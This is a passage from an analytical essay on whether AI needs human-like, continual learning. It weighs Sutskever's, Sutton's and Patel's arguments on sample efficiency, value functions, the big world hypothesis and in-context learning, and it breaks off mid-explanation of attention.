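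The term spread for a reason closer to the one Sutskever gives. Around 2002, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI" and wanted something less controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had doubts about "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair description of a program like Deep Blue, which played chess well. Their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI" in its first paragraph and gives chess as the first example.

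But Pennachin and Goertzel meant a system that could learn, rather than one stocked with knowledge. They listed five abilities that an AGI should have, including learning from its environment and teachers, and getting better at new kinds of problems with experience. They were unimpressed by Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense knowledge into a database since the 1980s. They also wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general". Sutskever's criticism therefore doesn't apply to AGI as its early advocates understood it. It applies better to later definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based on the work a system can do.

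The claim about pretraining is roughly true, with the exceptions described in the previous section, such as rare facts. Sutskever was well placed to know whether people at the time concluded that pretraining would deliver AGI, though even in 2023 he expected AGI to take a somewhat different form.

The claim that humans are not AGIs is more contentious. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't keep enough of the possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis calls a system general if it could in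 theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain comes close to meeting that definition.

LeCun and Sutskever both deny that people are general, but Sutskever points to skills people haven't learned yet, such as surgery for a 15-year-old, while LeCun points to limits that learning can't remove, such as a grandmaster's inability to play chess as well as a computer. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answer Hassabis by pointing to limits on memory, time and attention, which leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's definition is also awkward for Sutskever, because if generality means the capacity to learn, a 15-year-old already has it. Sutskever and Hassabis would then still agree that learning is what matters and disagree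 mainly about the word "general".

The comparison with a single person is also a little unfair, because the charter's definition measures a system against the whole workforce, a standard no individual was likely to meet.

Few people would deny that humans learn most of what they know, but it's uncertain how much of a foundation they need first. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. He described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when told about the second. However, he didn't say how to measure depth, and a 15-year-old has already had 15 years to build a foundation.

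### What "overshot" could mean

Sutskever said that AGI and pretraining overshot the target "in some sense". He may have meant that models hold far more knowledge than general intelligence requires, or that the pursuit of knowledge drew developers away from work on learning.

Models clearly have surplus knowledge. A person can be intelligent without knowing organic chemistry, Mongolian history or the usual layout of an invoice, but a large model knows something about all three. This surplus is a defect only if it makes the model too expensive or interferes with understanding. Sutskever hinted that it might interfere when he complained about depth, but he gave no evidence that a model would understand more if it knew less.

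His evidence that developers neglected learning is mostly his own observation of the industry. He said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". More data and chips were a low-risk investment, whereas a research project might produce nothing, so the companies all did much the same thing. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) gives a reason to believe him. Patel isn't sure that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and he credits most of the progress to more and better data. He notes that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can copy data by querying a model but can't copy training tricks that way, so data is probably behind most of the gains. This is suggestive, though methods also spread through papers and employees who change companies.

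Companies aiming at AGI still wanted better learners, though that aim may well have affected how much money they put into building them. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that Hassabis included continual learning in his list of missing breakthroughs. Scaling also produced some learning ability by accident, since GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples in its context window.

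Even if developers did overshoot in both senses, they shouldn't necessarily build a 15-year-old now. People learn on the job because nobody can copy a surgeon's training into someone else's head. Gubrud noted in 1997 that a machine can be copied "without a 20-year educational process". A developer might therefore reach the same abilities by training one model on every job, at enormous expense, and then copying it. A reader named Nathan made a related objection to Patel's essay, comparing the focus on sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of your strengths. He wrote that the human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that it would lead to the most interesting AI. Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling, but that comparing models with people shows which problems remain to be solved before AGI.

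Broad knowledge may also make fast learning possible. A model trained on a million invoices can adopt a firm's house style from one sentence of instruction, while a real 15-year-old might first have to learn what a purchase order is. If so, a fast learner needs some of the knowledge that Sutskever counts as overshoot.

Patel has evidence against this, at least for skills that developers train into the weights. Even after pretraining, each new skill takes hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and scoring rules. There are job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files so that models can learn to do the same. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. Both observations could be right if broad knowledge speeds up learning in the context window far more than learning in the weights.

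The learner might also become the finished mind over time. Patel suggested in the interview that copies of one learner could take different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. That would produce a single model that could do every job, which is AGI in the sense Sutskever rejects. Sutskever expected specialists instead. If a company had spent heavily on becoming superb at litigation, for example, competitors would struggle to catch up and would look for other niches. When Patel objected that one company could put a copy of its learner into every job, Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that this wouldn't happen.

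### The students, the driver and the value function

Sutskever's main support for the argument is that people learn better than models do. In one of his examples, two students take up competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the student with 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are an even more extreme version of the student with 10,000 hours, because developers collect every competitive programming problem ever written and then generate more.

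The example is vivid but doesn't explain much. The student with 100 hours must have had some ability beforehand, and when Patel asked what it was, Sutskever called it the "it" factor and recalled a fellow undergraduate who had it. The story also doesn't show that long practice harmed the other student. Sutskever used the example to explain why models in 2025 did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. That puzzle is smaller now, since Patel wrote seven months later that AI companies' revenues suggest enormous value in training models for common tasks.

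In another example, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn. Sutskever's explanation is that the teenager has a value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going. Most reinforcement learning of language models, as he described it, works without one. The model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer, and only then does it get a score, which training applies to every step alike. A value function *V* estimates the final score *R* from the situation *s* partway through, so that training can use the change in the estimate without waiting for the end:

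$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad \delta = V(s_{\text{later}}) - V(s_{\text{earlier}})$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of finishing a proof. It picks an approach, and a thousand steps later its chance is down to 10%. The change *δ* is −0.5, which is enough to make the model less likely to choose that approach next time, even though the attempt isn't over. The teenager gets the same kind of signal when the car drifts toward the curb.

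Sutskever said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, and he didn't claim that it was the missing ingredient. Patel mentioned that DeepSeek's researchers had found it hard to judge an attempt partway through, because a model may pursue a wrong idea and then turn back. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

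Sutskever connected value functions to emotions through the case of a man who lost his emotional responses after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions, which evolution built in, are an important part of the human value function.

This weakens Sutskever's use of driving as an example of a better way of learning. If the value function explains why the teenager learns so fast, and evolution supplied part of that function, then evolution explains part of the learning. Sutskever also said that evolution has given people a great deal for vision and movement, and that he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five. Patel argues that the teenager still needs far less data even if their whole life counts as training. He counts 20 hours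 of practice plus about 16 years of physical experience, and says Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

Evolution may have prepared people for skills their ancestors used for millions of years, so Sutskever relied mainly on mathematics and programming. Our ancestors never needed to write software, so if people learn programming quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He also cited language, though less firmly. It is the weakest case because researchers still disagree about the linguist Noam Chomsky's long-standing argument that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn constraints.

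Recent skills can also depend on old abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. A student of algebra may likewise rely on an evolved sense of space or quantity. Sutskever finds it mysterious how evolution made people care about their standing in society, which no sense organ detects. If nobody knows how the genome produces that concern, it's hard to be sure what else it produces. His argument makes it unlikely that people are born with anything like detailed knowledge of programming, but evolution may still have produced the better learning method he thinks people have.

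### How much text a person and a model need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. This seems reasonable, since 2,000 words in every waking hour, at 16 hours a day for 18 years, would come to 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a factor of a million, but that requires 200 trillion tokens. At 10 trillion the factor is 50,000, and for Olmo 3, which trained on 5.5 trillion, it is about 27,500.

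The estimate for people may be too high. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over 18 years that would be roughly 50 to 170 million tokens, which would make the gap up to four times wider.

People also take in far more than words. Patel estimates that all the sensory information a person receives by adulthood would amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The table shows how many times more data a model gets than a person under different assumptions.

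| Human input by adulthood | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens (words only) | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
| 10 billion tokens (all senses, low estimate) | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 100 billion tokens (all senses, higher estimate) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Counting sensory input therefore removes most of the gap, but not all of it. LeCun thinks this input is essential, and told an audience at Davos that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Patel doubts that the senses explain much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. These cases show that intelligence doesn't depend on any one sense, but deaf people still see, blind people still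 hear, and both move around and handle things. People may still need a lot of sensory experience of some kind.

A more basic difficulty is that people and models learn different things from their data. A model trained on trillions of tokens can discuss tax law in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do. A fair comparison would measure how much data each needs to reach the same result.

### Small models, evolution and shared costs

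The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to such a comparison. Since 2023, its entrants have trained models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues chose the larger limit because a child hears between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12. Just over half of the text they supplied was speech or scripted dialogue. On the contest's tests of grammar, language understanding and generalization, the best entries in the first year outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn a good deal of English from roughly the number of words a child hears. Most of a large model's text must be teaching it something else, presumably knowledge, which supports the view that models hold more knowledge than intelligence requires.

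In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the first three rounds and related studies, and found that the small models generally still do worse than people on tests of syntax. A typical test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "The invoices on the desk are late" than to "The invoices on the desk is late". People can tell that the second sentence is wrong without seeing the first, so the test already favors the models.

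Many entrants also trained on the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organizers defended this by saying that people go back over their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think the comparison needs more justification. On grammar, a model with ten times a child's exposure still falls somewhat short, so it is less sample-efficient than a child, but by far less than a factor of a million.

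The contest has also shown how little anyone knows about what children do differently. Many entrants trained their models on simple text first and harder text later, but this brought no consistent improvement. Grammar is also only a small part of what Sutskever's 15-year-old would have to learn, since a model with excellent grammar may know nothing about accounting.

Patel argues that the human genome is too small for evolution to have done the equivalent of pretraining, which would let a baby start with the results of billions of years of data. By Patel's figures, the genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, only 1% to 2% of which codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome actually needs only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters can be stored in two bits. That is too little space for anything like a trained model's weights, but evolution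 could have stored good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, as Patel suggests, and these might greatly reduce the data needed.

His better answer is that even if pretraining is only catching up with evolution, the catching up should be finished when pretraining ends, and the model should then learn new skills from few examples. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs a great many examples to learn a new skill.

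A third possibility is that models are inefficient because they are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Bigger models do learn more from the same text, but Hoffmann's formula from the previous section limits how much this can help. If a developer has divided computing power optimally, the loss due to the model's finite size is *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times the loss due to finite data. An infinitely large model would have no loss from its size, so the loss from finite data could rise to 1.82 times its old value without making the total worse. The data needed would then fall by a factor of

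$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

The factor is about 7 with the refitted constants. Patel puts it at about 10 and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

Some of his readers objected that loss is the wrong thing to hold fixed. One wrote that people would do much worse than models at predicting the next token, so the comparison favors people by leaving out the task models train for. Another suggested that a slightly lower loss might take a model past some threshold where it learns new things much faster. Readers of Patel's essay claim that models already learn this fast when they pick up a language from the context window. The formula can't rule out such a threshold, because it predicts only loss. But anyone who expects larger models to learn as efficiently as people is counting on a change that the scaling laws don't predict.

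The most practical objection is that inefficient learning may not matter much. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, as Patel says, but a model can do that reading once and then serve everyone. If 100 million people use a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, its training took one million tokens per user, far fewer than the 200 million it takes to bring up one accountant.

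This works for tasks that many people share, but not for one firm's invoice rules or a job that brings unfamiliar problems every day. Patel thinks that even software engineering is such a job, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One reader of Patel's essay called the plan circular, since it relies on poor learners to discover how to learn well. Another replied that an inefficient search can still find an efficient method if the search is large enough. That seems right, and evolution is an example, although it took billions of years.

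Sutskever told Patel that companies could earn "stupendous" revenue even if their approach stalled. He claimed only that such systems would still lack something people have. The cost-sharing argument counters the view that poor sample efficiency makes current models useless, which Sutskever didn't express.

### His forecast and what he left out

Sutskever told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, might exist in "5 to 20" years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045, counting from the interview. He gave no probabilities or reasoning for the range. Two months later, Hassabis gave five to ten years for human-level AGI, according to Fortune. Their forecasts overlap even though Hassabis has much more faith in present methods. Legg, who had proposed the term AGI, expected a "minimal" version that could handle many human cognitive tasks as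 early as 2028, according to The Decoder.

Sutskever also predicted that what companies were doing in 2025 would "go some distance and then peter out". He immediately qualified this, saying that it would keep improving without being the real thing, and he made the same point more clearly in a post on X three days later. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 therefore doesn't refute him, although it would have surprised anyone who took "peter out" literally.

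Sutskever does not explain how to achieve human-like learning, which is a large gap in his argument. When Patel asked how training would have to change, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and that this was one of them. He expects that when one company succeeds, its competitors will see only that something different is possible and will have to work out the method themselves.

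Sutskever offered people as proof that such learning can exist, but he gave no method for it. People are good evidence that it is physically possible, but they don't show that anyone can build it with present chips or within twenty years. Sutskever also raised a possible obstacle, that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If they do, part of what looks like a better way of learning could just be more computing power.

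## The case that intelligence must be learned from experience

Sutskever reached his view by comparing models with people. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, reached a more radical view by asking what intelligence is. Patel, who interviewed both of them, bases his own argument on what makes employees useful.

### Imitation without a goal

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a chess program is intelligent to some degree because it computes moves to win. Sutton said that predicting the next token is not a goal, because even a good prediction does not affect which tokens arrive or change anything else in the world.

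Sutton argued that without a goal there is also no right thing to say. Suppose an assistant writes to a client that an invoice is due on Friday. Pretraining rewards the sentence if it resembles what people write in such letters, whether or not the client pays. Reinforcement learning could reward the payment. Sutton concluded that pretraining can't even supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and a model trained this way has no truth to check its guesses against.

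Sutton also denied that language models have a model of the world, because they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a language model how a user will respond. Sutton replied that it will answer but won't be surprised by what the user does. For example, the model doesn't change if a client writes back that an invoice was wrong.

This criticism is too strong when applied to pretraining, because the training text contains clients' replies as well as the letters they received, and every wrong guess about a reply adjusts the weights. The criticism is correct about the weights of a frozen model, which stay the same whatever the client writes.

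Patel's main reply was that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals. He argued that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad presumably had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted this but thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can compute what follows from a set of assumptions but has to act in the world to learn the consequences of its actions.

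The reply still answers much of the objection, since coding models now run their programs and get feedback on whether the code works. Sutton's description fits GPT-3 better than it fits the models of 2026. But most of the feedback comes from practice tasks that the developer built, and it ends when the model is released.

### From human data to experience

Sutton had set out an alternative a few months earlier with David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go programs and is now at the company Ineffable Intelligence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the recent history of AI into periods. In the era of simulation, programs mastered Go, poker and StarCraft by trial and error, but they couldn't move from closed games with exact scores to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. In the era of human data, programs gained much broader abilities but lost the capacity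 to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience to combine that breadth with the capacity for discovery.

An agent of this kind would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas today's assistants mostly start again with each conversation. A language tutor, for example, could work with a student for years and change its methods as it learned what worked. The agent would act through software, instruments and robots as well as dialogue, and it would plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

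The agent's rewards would also come from the consequences of its actions, which Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards. They give the example of a cake recipe. An expert who scores recipes by reading them can reward only what they already appreciate, so the agent can't find a better recipe that looks wrong on paper. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton think that relying on experts' advance judgments limits what an agent can achieve.

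Grounded signals such as profit or heart rate are easy to find, but few people would want an agent that pursued only one of them. Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that turns a user's request into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user is. They present this as a sketch and say other approaches may work too.

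"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses the history of physics to argue that human data isn't enough. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. An agent that only imitates people has no way to move beyond their current thinking.

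Silver and Sutton's main evidence is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It therefore got about a thousand times as much data from experience as from human proofs. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning started from a pretrained language model. But both systems began with human data, so they also fit the view that imitation should come first and experience afterwards.

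### Whether imitation is a good start

In his interview with Sutton, Patel defended pretraining as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successful attempts only if the model makes some. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that wrote at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. A pretrained model gets many answers right some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning successes to strengthen. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel compares pretraining to fossil fuels, which civilization needed on its way to renewable energy.

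Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, possibly because researchers become attached to the approach, and that methods that scale better then overtake theirs. He was drawing on his well-known 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he observed that over 70 years, general methods that use more and more computation, namely search and learning, beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

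Supporters of scaling cite the same essay, because pretraining is a general method that turns enormous computing power into ability. Sutton thinks language models fit the essay both as a use of massive computation and as a way of putting in human knowledge. Because they depend on human knowledge, he expects systems that learn from experience to replace them. The essay can't establish which reading is right, and later in the interview Sutton himself called its lesson an observation about one period of history that needn't hold for the next 70 years.

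The best precedent for Sutton's view is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor, AlphaGo, by using no human games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go and could play any number of games against itself. An agent learning accountancy without human examples would have to make its early mistakes on real clients or in a simulation built from human knowledge.

They also disagreed about children. Patel thought that children learn a lot by copying, while Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to follow, and that animals have no basic learning process called imitation. He would rather understand squirrels, which learn without schooling, and thinks that this would take researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait,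 find the seal and prepare the meat safely, and no one could work out every step alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small addition to trial and error. It may be small, but Patel seems to be right that a theory of the intelligence people use at work has to explain it, because nearly everything an accountant is paid to do is learned this way.

### A world bigger than the learner

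Sutton has another argument, the big world hypothesis, which would apply even to a model with a clear goal. He developed it with his former student Khurram Javed. In Javed's version, according to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent can't represent the best way to act and has to use an approximation. Sutton and Javed conclude that the agent should keep revising that approximation.

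The hypothesis applies even in a world whose rules never change. A learner moves around in that world, and if it has too little capacity to cover everything, it may do better by adapting to the part it is in. This is easy to confuse with the simpler point that the world changes, so a model with a June cutoff will be wrong about a tax rate that changed in July.

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, a thesis that Sutton supervised, gives a small example. A learner wanders at random among twenty places, ten black and ten white, with each color in one block. Now and then it looks at the color, and it has to predict what it will see. It can store only one number, *w*, from which it computes the probability *y* of seeing black. After each look it corrects the number:

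$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s-y)$$

Here *s* is 1 if the learner saw black and 0 if it saw white. The step size *α* sets how strongly the learner reacts. The loss is the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining.

Half the places are black, so the best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, with a loss of 0.69. If the learner starts at *w* = 0 with a step size of 4 and sees black, *w* rises to 2 and its next prediction is 88%. If it sees black again, the loss is only 0.13. If it then crosses into the white region, the loss is about 2.6, but the correction lowers its prediction of black to 23%. No single value of *w* is right everywhere, so the learner does better by following its own position, which Koop calls tracking.

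| Probability of looking at each step | Best step size tested | Loss with tracking | Loss of best fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Tracking helps less when the learner looks rarely, because the learner may have wandered into the other region since it last looked. With a very large step size, tracking did worse than the fixed prediction. So the benefit depends on recent experience predicting what comes next, as it usually does for someone who works at the same firm every day.

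The example doesn't show that a language model's weights have to change. The losing predictor can't use any information about where it is. A fixed rule that gave a high probability to the last color it saw would also do far better than 0.69 when looks are frequent, and a frozen model with a context window can follow such a rule. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that learning may happen in context as well as in the weights. Koop's learner needs some kind of memory that changes while it is in use.

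Koop also tested the idea on Go, using a five-by-five board. One program learned a single, fixed way of judging positions. Another started each game from scratch and learned during play by simulating games from the current position. The second program won most of their games with less training overall. A program with both a stable long-term memory and a short-term memory for the current game beat programs with only one of the two. That design resembles a pretrained model with a fast learner on top, although its long-term memory came from playing and not from imitating people.

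*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent always has less capacity than the world it is trying to model, because it is part of that world. This answers the common objection that the limit on capacity is artificial and that a bigger computer would remove it. The paper proves that such an agent is equivalent to one that partially observes an environment with infinitely many states. In its experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the broad class that includes language models, struggled to keep learning new predictions, while simpler linear networks did better and improved with size.

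*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for a proper test of continual learning. A bigger learner should always gain from its extra capacity, and the best learner of any finite size should never stop learning. The real world may or may not come close to meeting these requirements. The hypothesis implies that a fixed approximation must lose something, but it doesn't specify how much. General knowledge of invoices might cover 99% of what a firm needs. The missing 1% could be trivial, or it could be the purchase-order number without which no invoice gets paid. Sutton told Patel that people become useful at work by learning such particulars, which nobody could have given them beforehand.

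### Oak Lab, and where Sutton parts from Sutskever

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. They hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sequoia Capital's August podcast episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, describes the goal as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants it thoroughly reworked.

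In a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton outlined an agent that keeps learning in every part, constructs new concepts and sets itself subtasks based on them. It also learns a separate step size for each weight. In Koop's example, the learner would work out for itself how strongly to react to each look. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, found that learning the step size made a dramatic difference on the black-and-white problem but only a small one on a similar problem with a fixed solution.

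These are plans, and one of the hardest parts, generalization, is unsolved. Sutton told Patel that no current method, including those of reinforcement learning, is good at making a learner generalize. He thinks that when deep learning systems do generalize, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. That strengthens the case for new ideas, but it gives no particular reason to expect learning from experience to supply them.

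Sutton's remarks in 2026 were a little kinder to language models. He told Sequoia's hosts that they represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method he helped to develop. He was harder on synthetic data. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* reports his argument that nobody can synthesize other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the world itself. Both points are reasonable for work that depends on other people or the physical world, but they have less force for mathematics and code.

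The same limit applies to Sutton's argument in June that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. OpenAI's models have solved open problems in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without real-world evidence. In medicine or business, a model may well need real-world results to evaluate an idea.

Sutskever doesn't go as far as Sutton. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling, and is now entering another age of research. He thinks scaling was productive before it began to run out, whereas Sutton thinks imitation was the wrong place to start. Sutskever's 15-year-old starts with a foundation, and his argument allows pretraining to provide it. Sutton would have no separate training phase, though he would happily copy an experienced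 agent so that the next one needn't start as an infant.

Sutton and Sutskever both consider a value function important, but they look to different examples. Sutskever's best evidence for superior human learning is mathematics and programming, which squirrels don't do. If a company made a pretrained model learn on the job as well as a person, Sutskever would have the learner he described, and Sutton would have been wrong about where to start.

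### What employees learn at work

Patel isn't committed to either theory. He starts from the common observation that a new employee takes about six months to become worth the cost. In that time the employee learns what the clients like, how the company really works and which mistakes cause trouble.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes people valuable. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has dozens of other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved, whereas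 you can just tell a person what to look for.

Patel also sees evidence for his view in what AI companies pay for, such as training tasks that teach models to use browsers and build spreadsheets. If models will soon learn such things on the job, he argues, this effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. But the training can be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. Teaching spreadsheets once is cheaper than having every customer do it, as Patel concedes for common tools, and a company that expects AGI in a few years still needs revenue before then. His stronger argument is that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, which no general training task will cover.

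### Practice that nobody can replay

Patel took this further in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable results, and he argues that the model must also be able to try the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. Coding is ideal because a developer can take a program with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work on each.

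Models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites, even though the results are just as easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't. Patel thinks this is partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing the same purchase. Companies have to build imitation sites and applications instead, which takes a lot of labor, though he expects coding models to eventually do this work. He also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

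Nobody can accurately simulate a lawsuit, a new company or an election. When Lyndon Johnson ran for the US Senate in Texas in 1948, the result came after months of campaigning, and he couldn't rerun the campaign with one speech changed to see which decisions had mattered. A model that needs a thousand attempts can't learn politics from campaigns like this.

The companies are betting that enough practice on replayable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to tasks that can't be replayed. Patel calls this an open question. His evidence against it happening is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. If skill doesn't transfer from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would it transfer from office exercises to building a business? He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is,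 since it was about the length of the text, not the kind of work.

Strictly speaking, this is an argument for sample efficiency. A model that updated its weights every night would still see only one 1948 election and would need to learn a lot from that one example. Continual learning matters because it would let the model keep what it had learned. Optimists reply that six months of work might fit into a longer context window.

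Patel also complains about waste. By his estimate, 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model. Yet only use in real organizations can reveal the mistakes a model makes there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. Cursor is an exception because it retrains its coding model on user interactions. Some of the waste may be deliberate, since a law firm may not want its supplier's model to learn from its cases.

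One reader of Patel's December essay thought that running many copies of a model could make up for its slow learning. Tens of thousands of deployed copies could identify which skills they lacked, build tasks to train those skills, and update the shared model. Even if this took a thousand times as much data as a person needs, the copies together might learn a new job faster than a person. The reader added that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

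Patel expects the returns to shrink even where copies can be sent. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their assignments, but the millionth would rarely find anything important that the others had missed. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

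## The reply that a frozen model can learn enough from its context

By November 2026 Patel had moved his forecast several years earlier. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. He still didn't think models could learn on the job, but he now thought they might soon invent a successor that could.

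This is one of three replies to people who think AI has to keep learning after release. In another, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that training already teaches models to learn within the context window, and that this may be enough. Others expect notes, document search and regular retraining to cover whatever the window can't hold. The researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks this might work but isn't sure.

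### A learning procedure stored in the weights

A model with fixed weights can learn from its context because pretraining gives it a procedure for using new text. Suppose the training text includes a file of forty invoices from one firm. At the first invoice, the model has no way to predict that this firm spells out the month. By the fifth, a model that uses the earlier invoices will assign a higher probability to "March" than to "03", which lowers its loss. The training text contains a huge number of documents like this, each with its own conventions, so learning to use earlier text lowers the loss far more than memorizing any one convention.

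The part of the model that looks back is attention. In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To process the token at position *t*, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and mixes their values according to how well they match:

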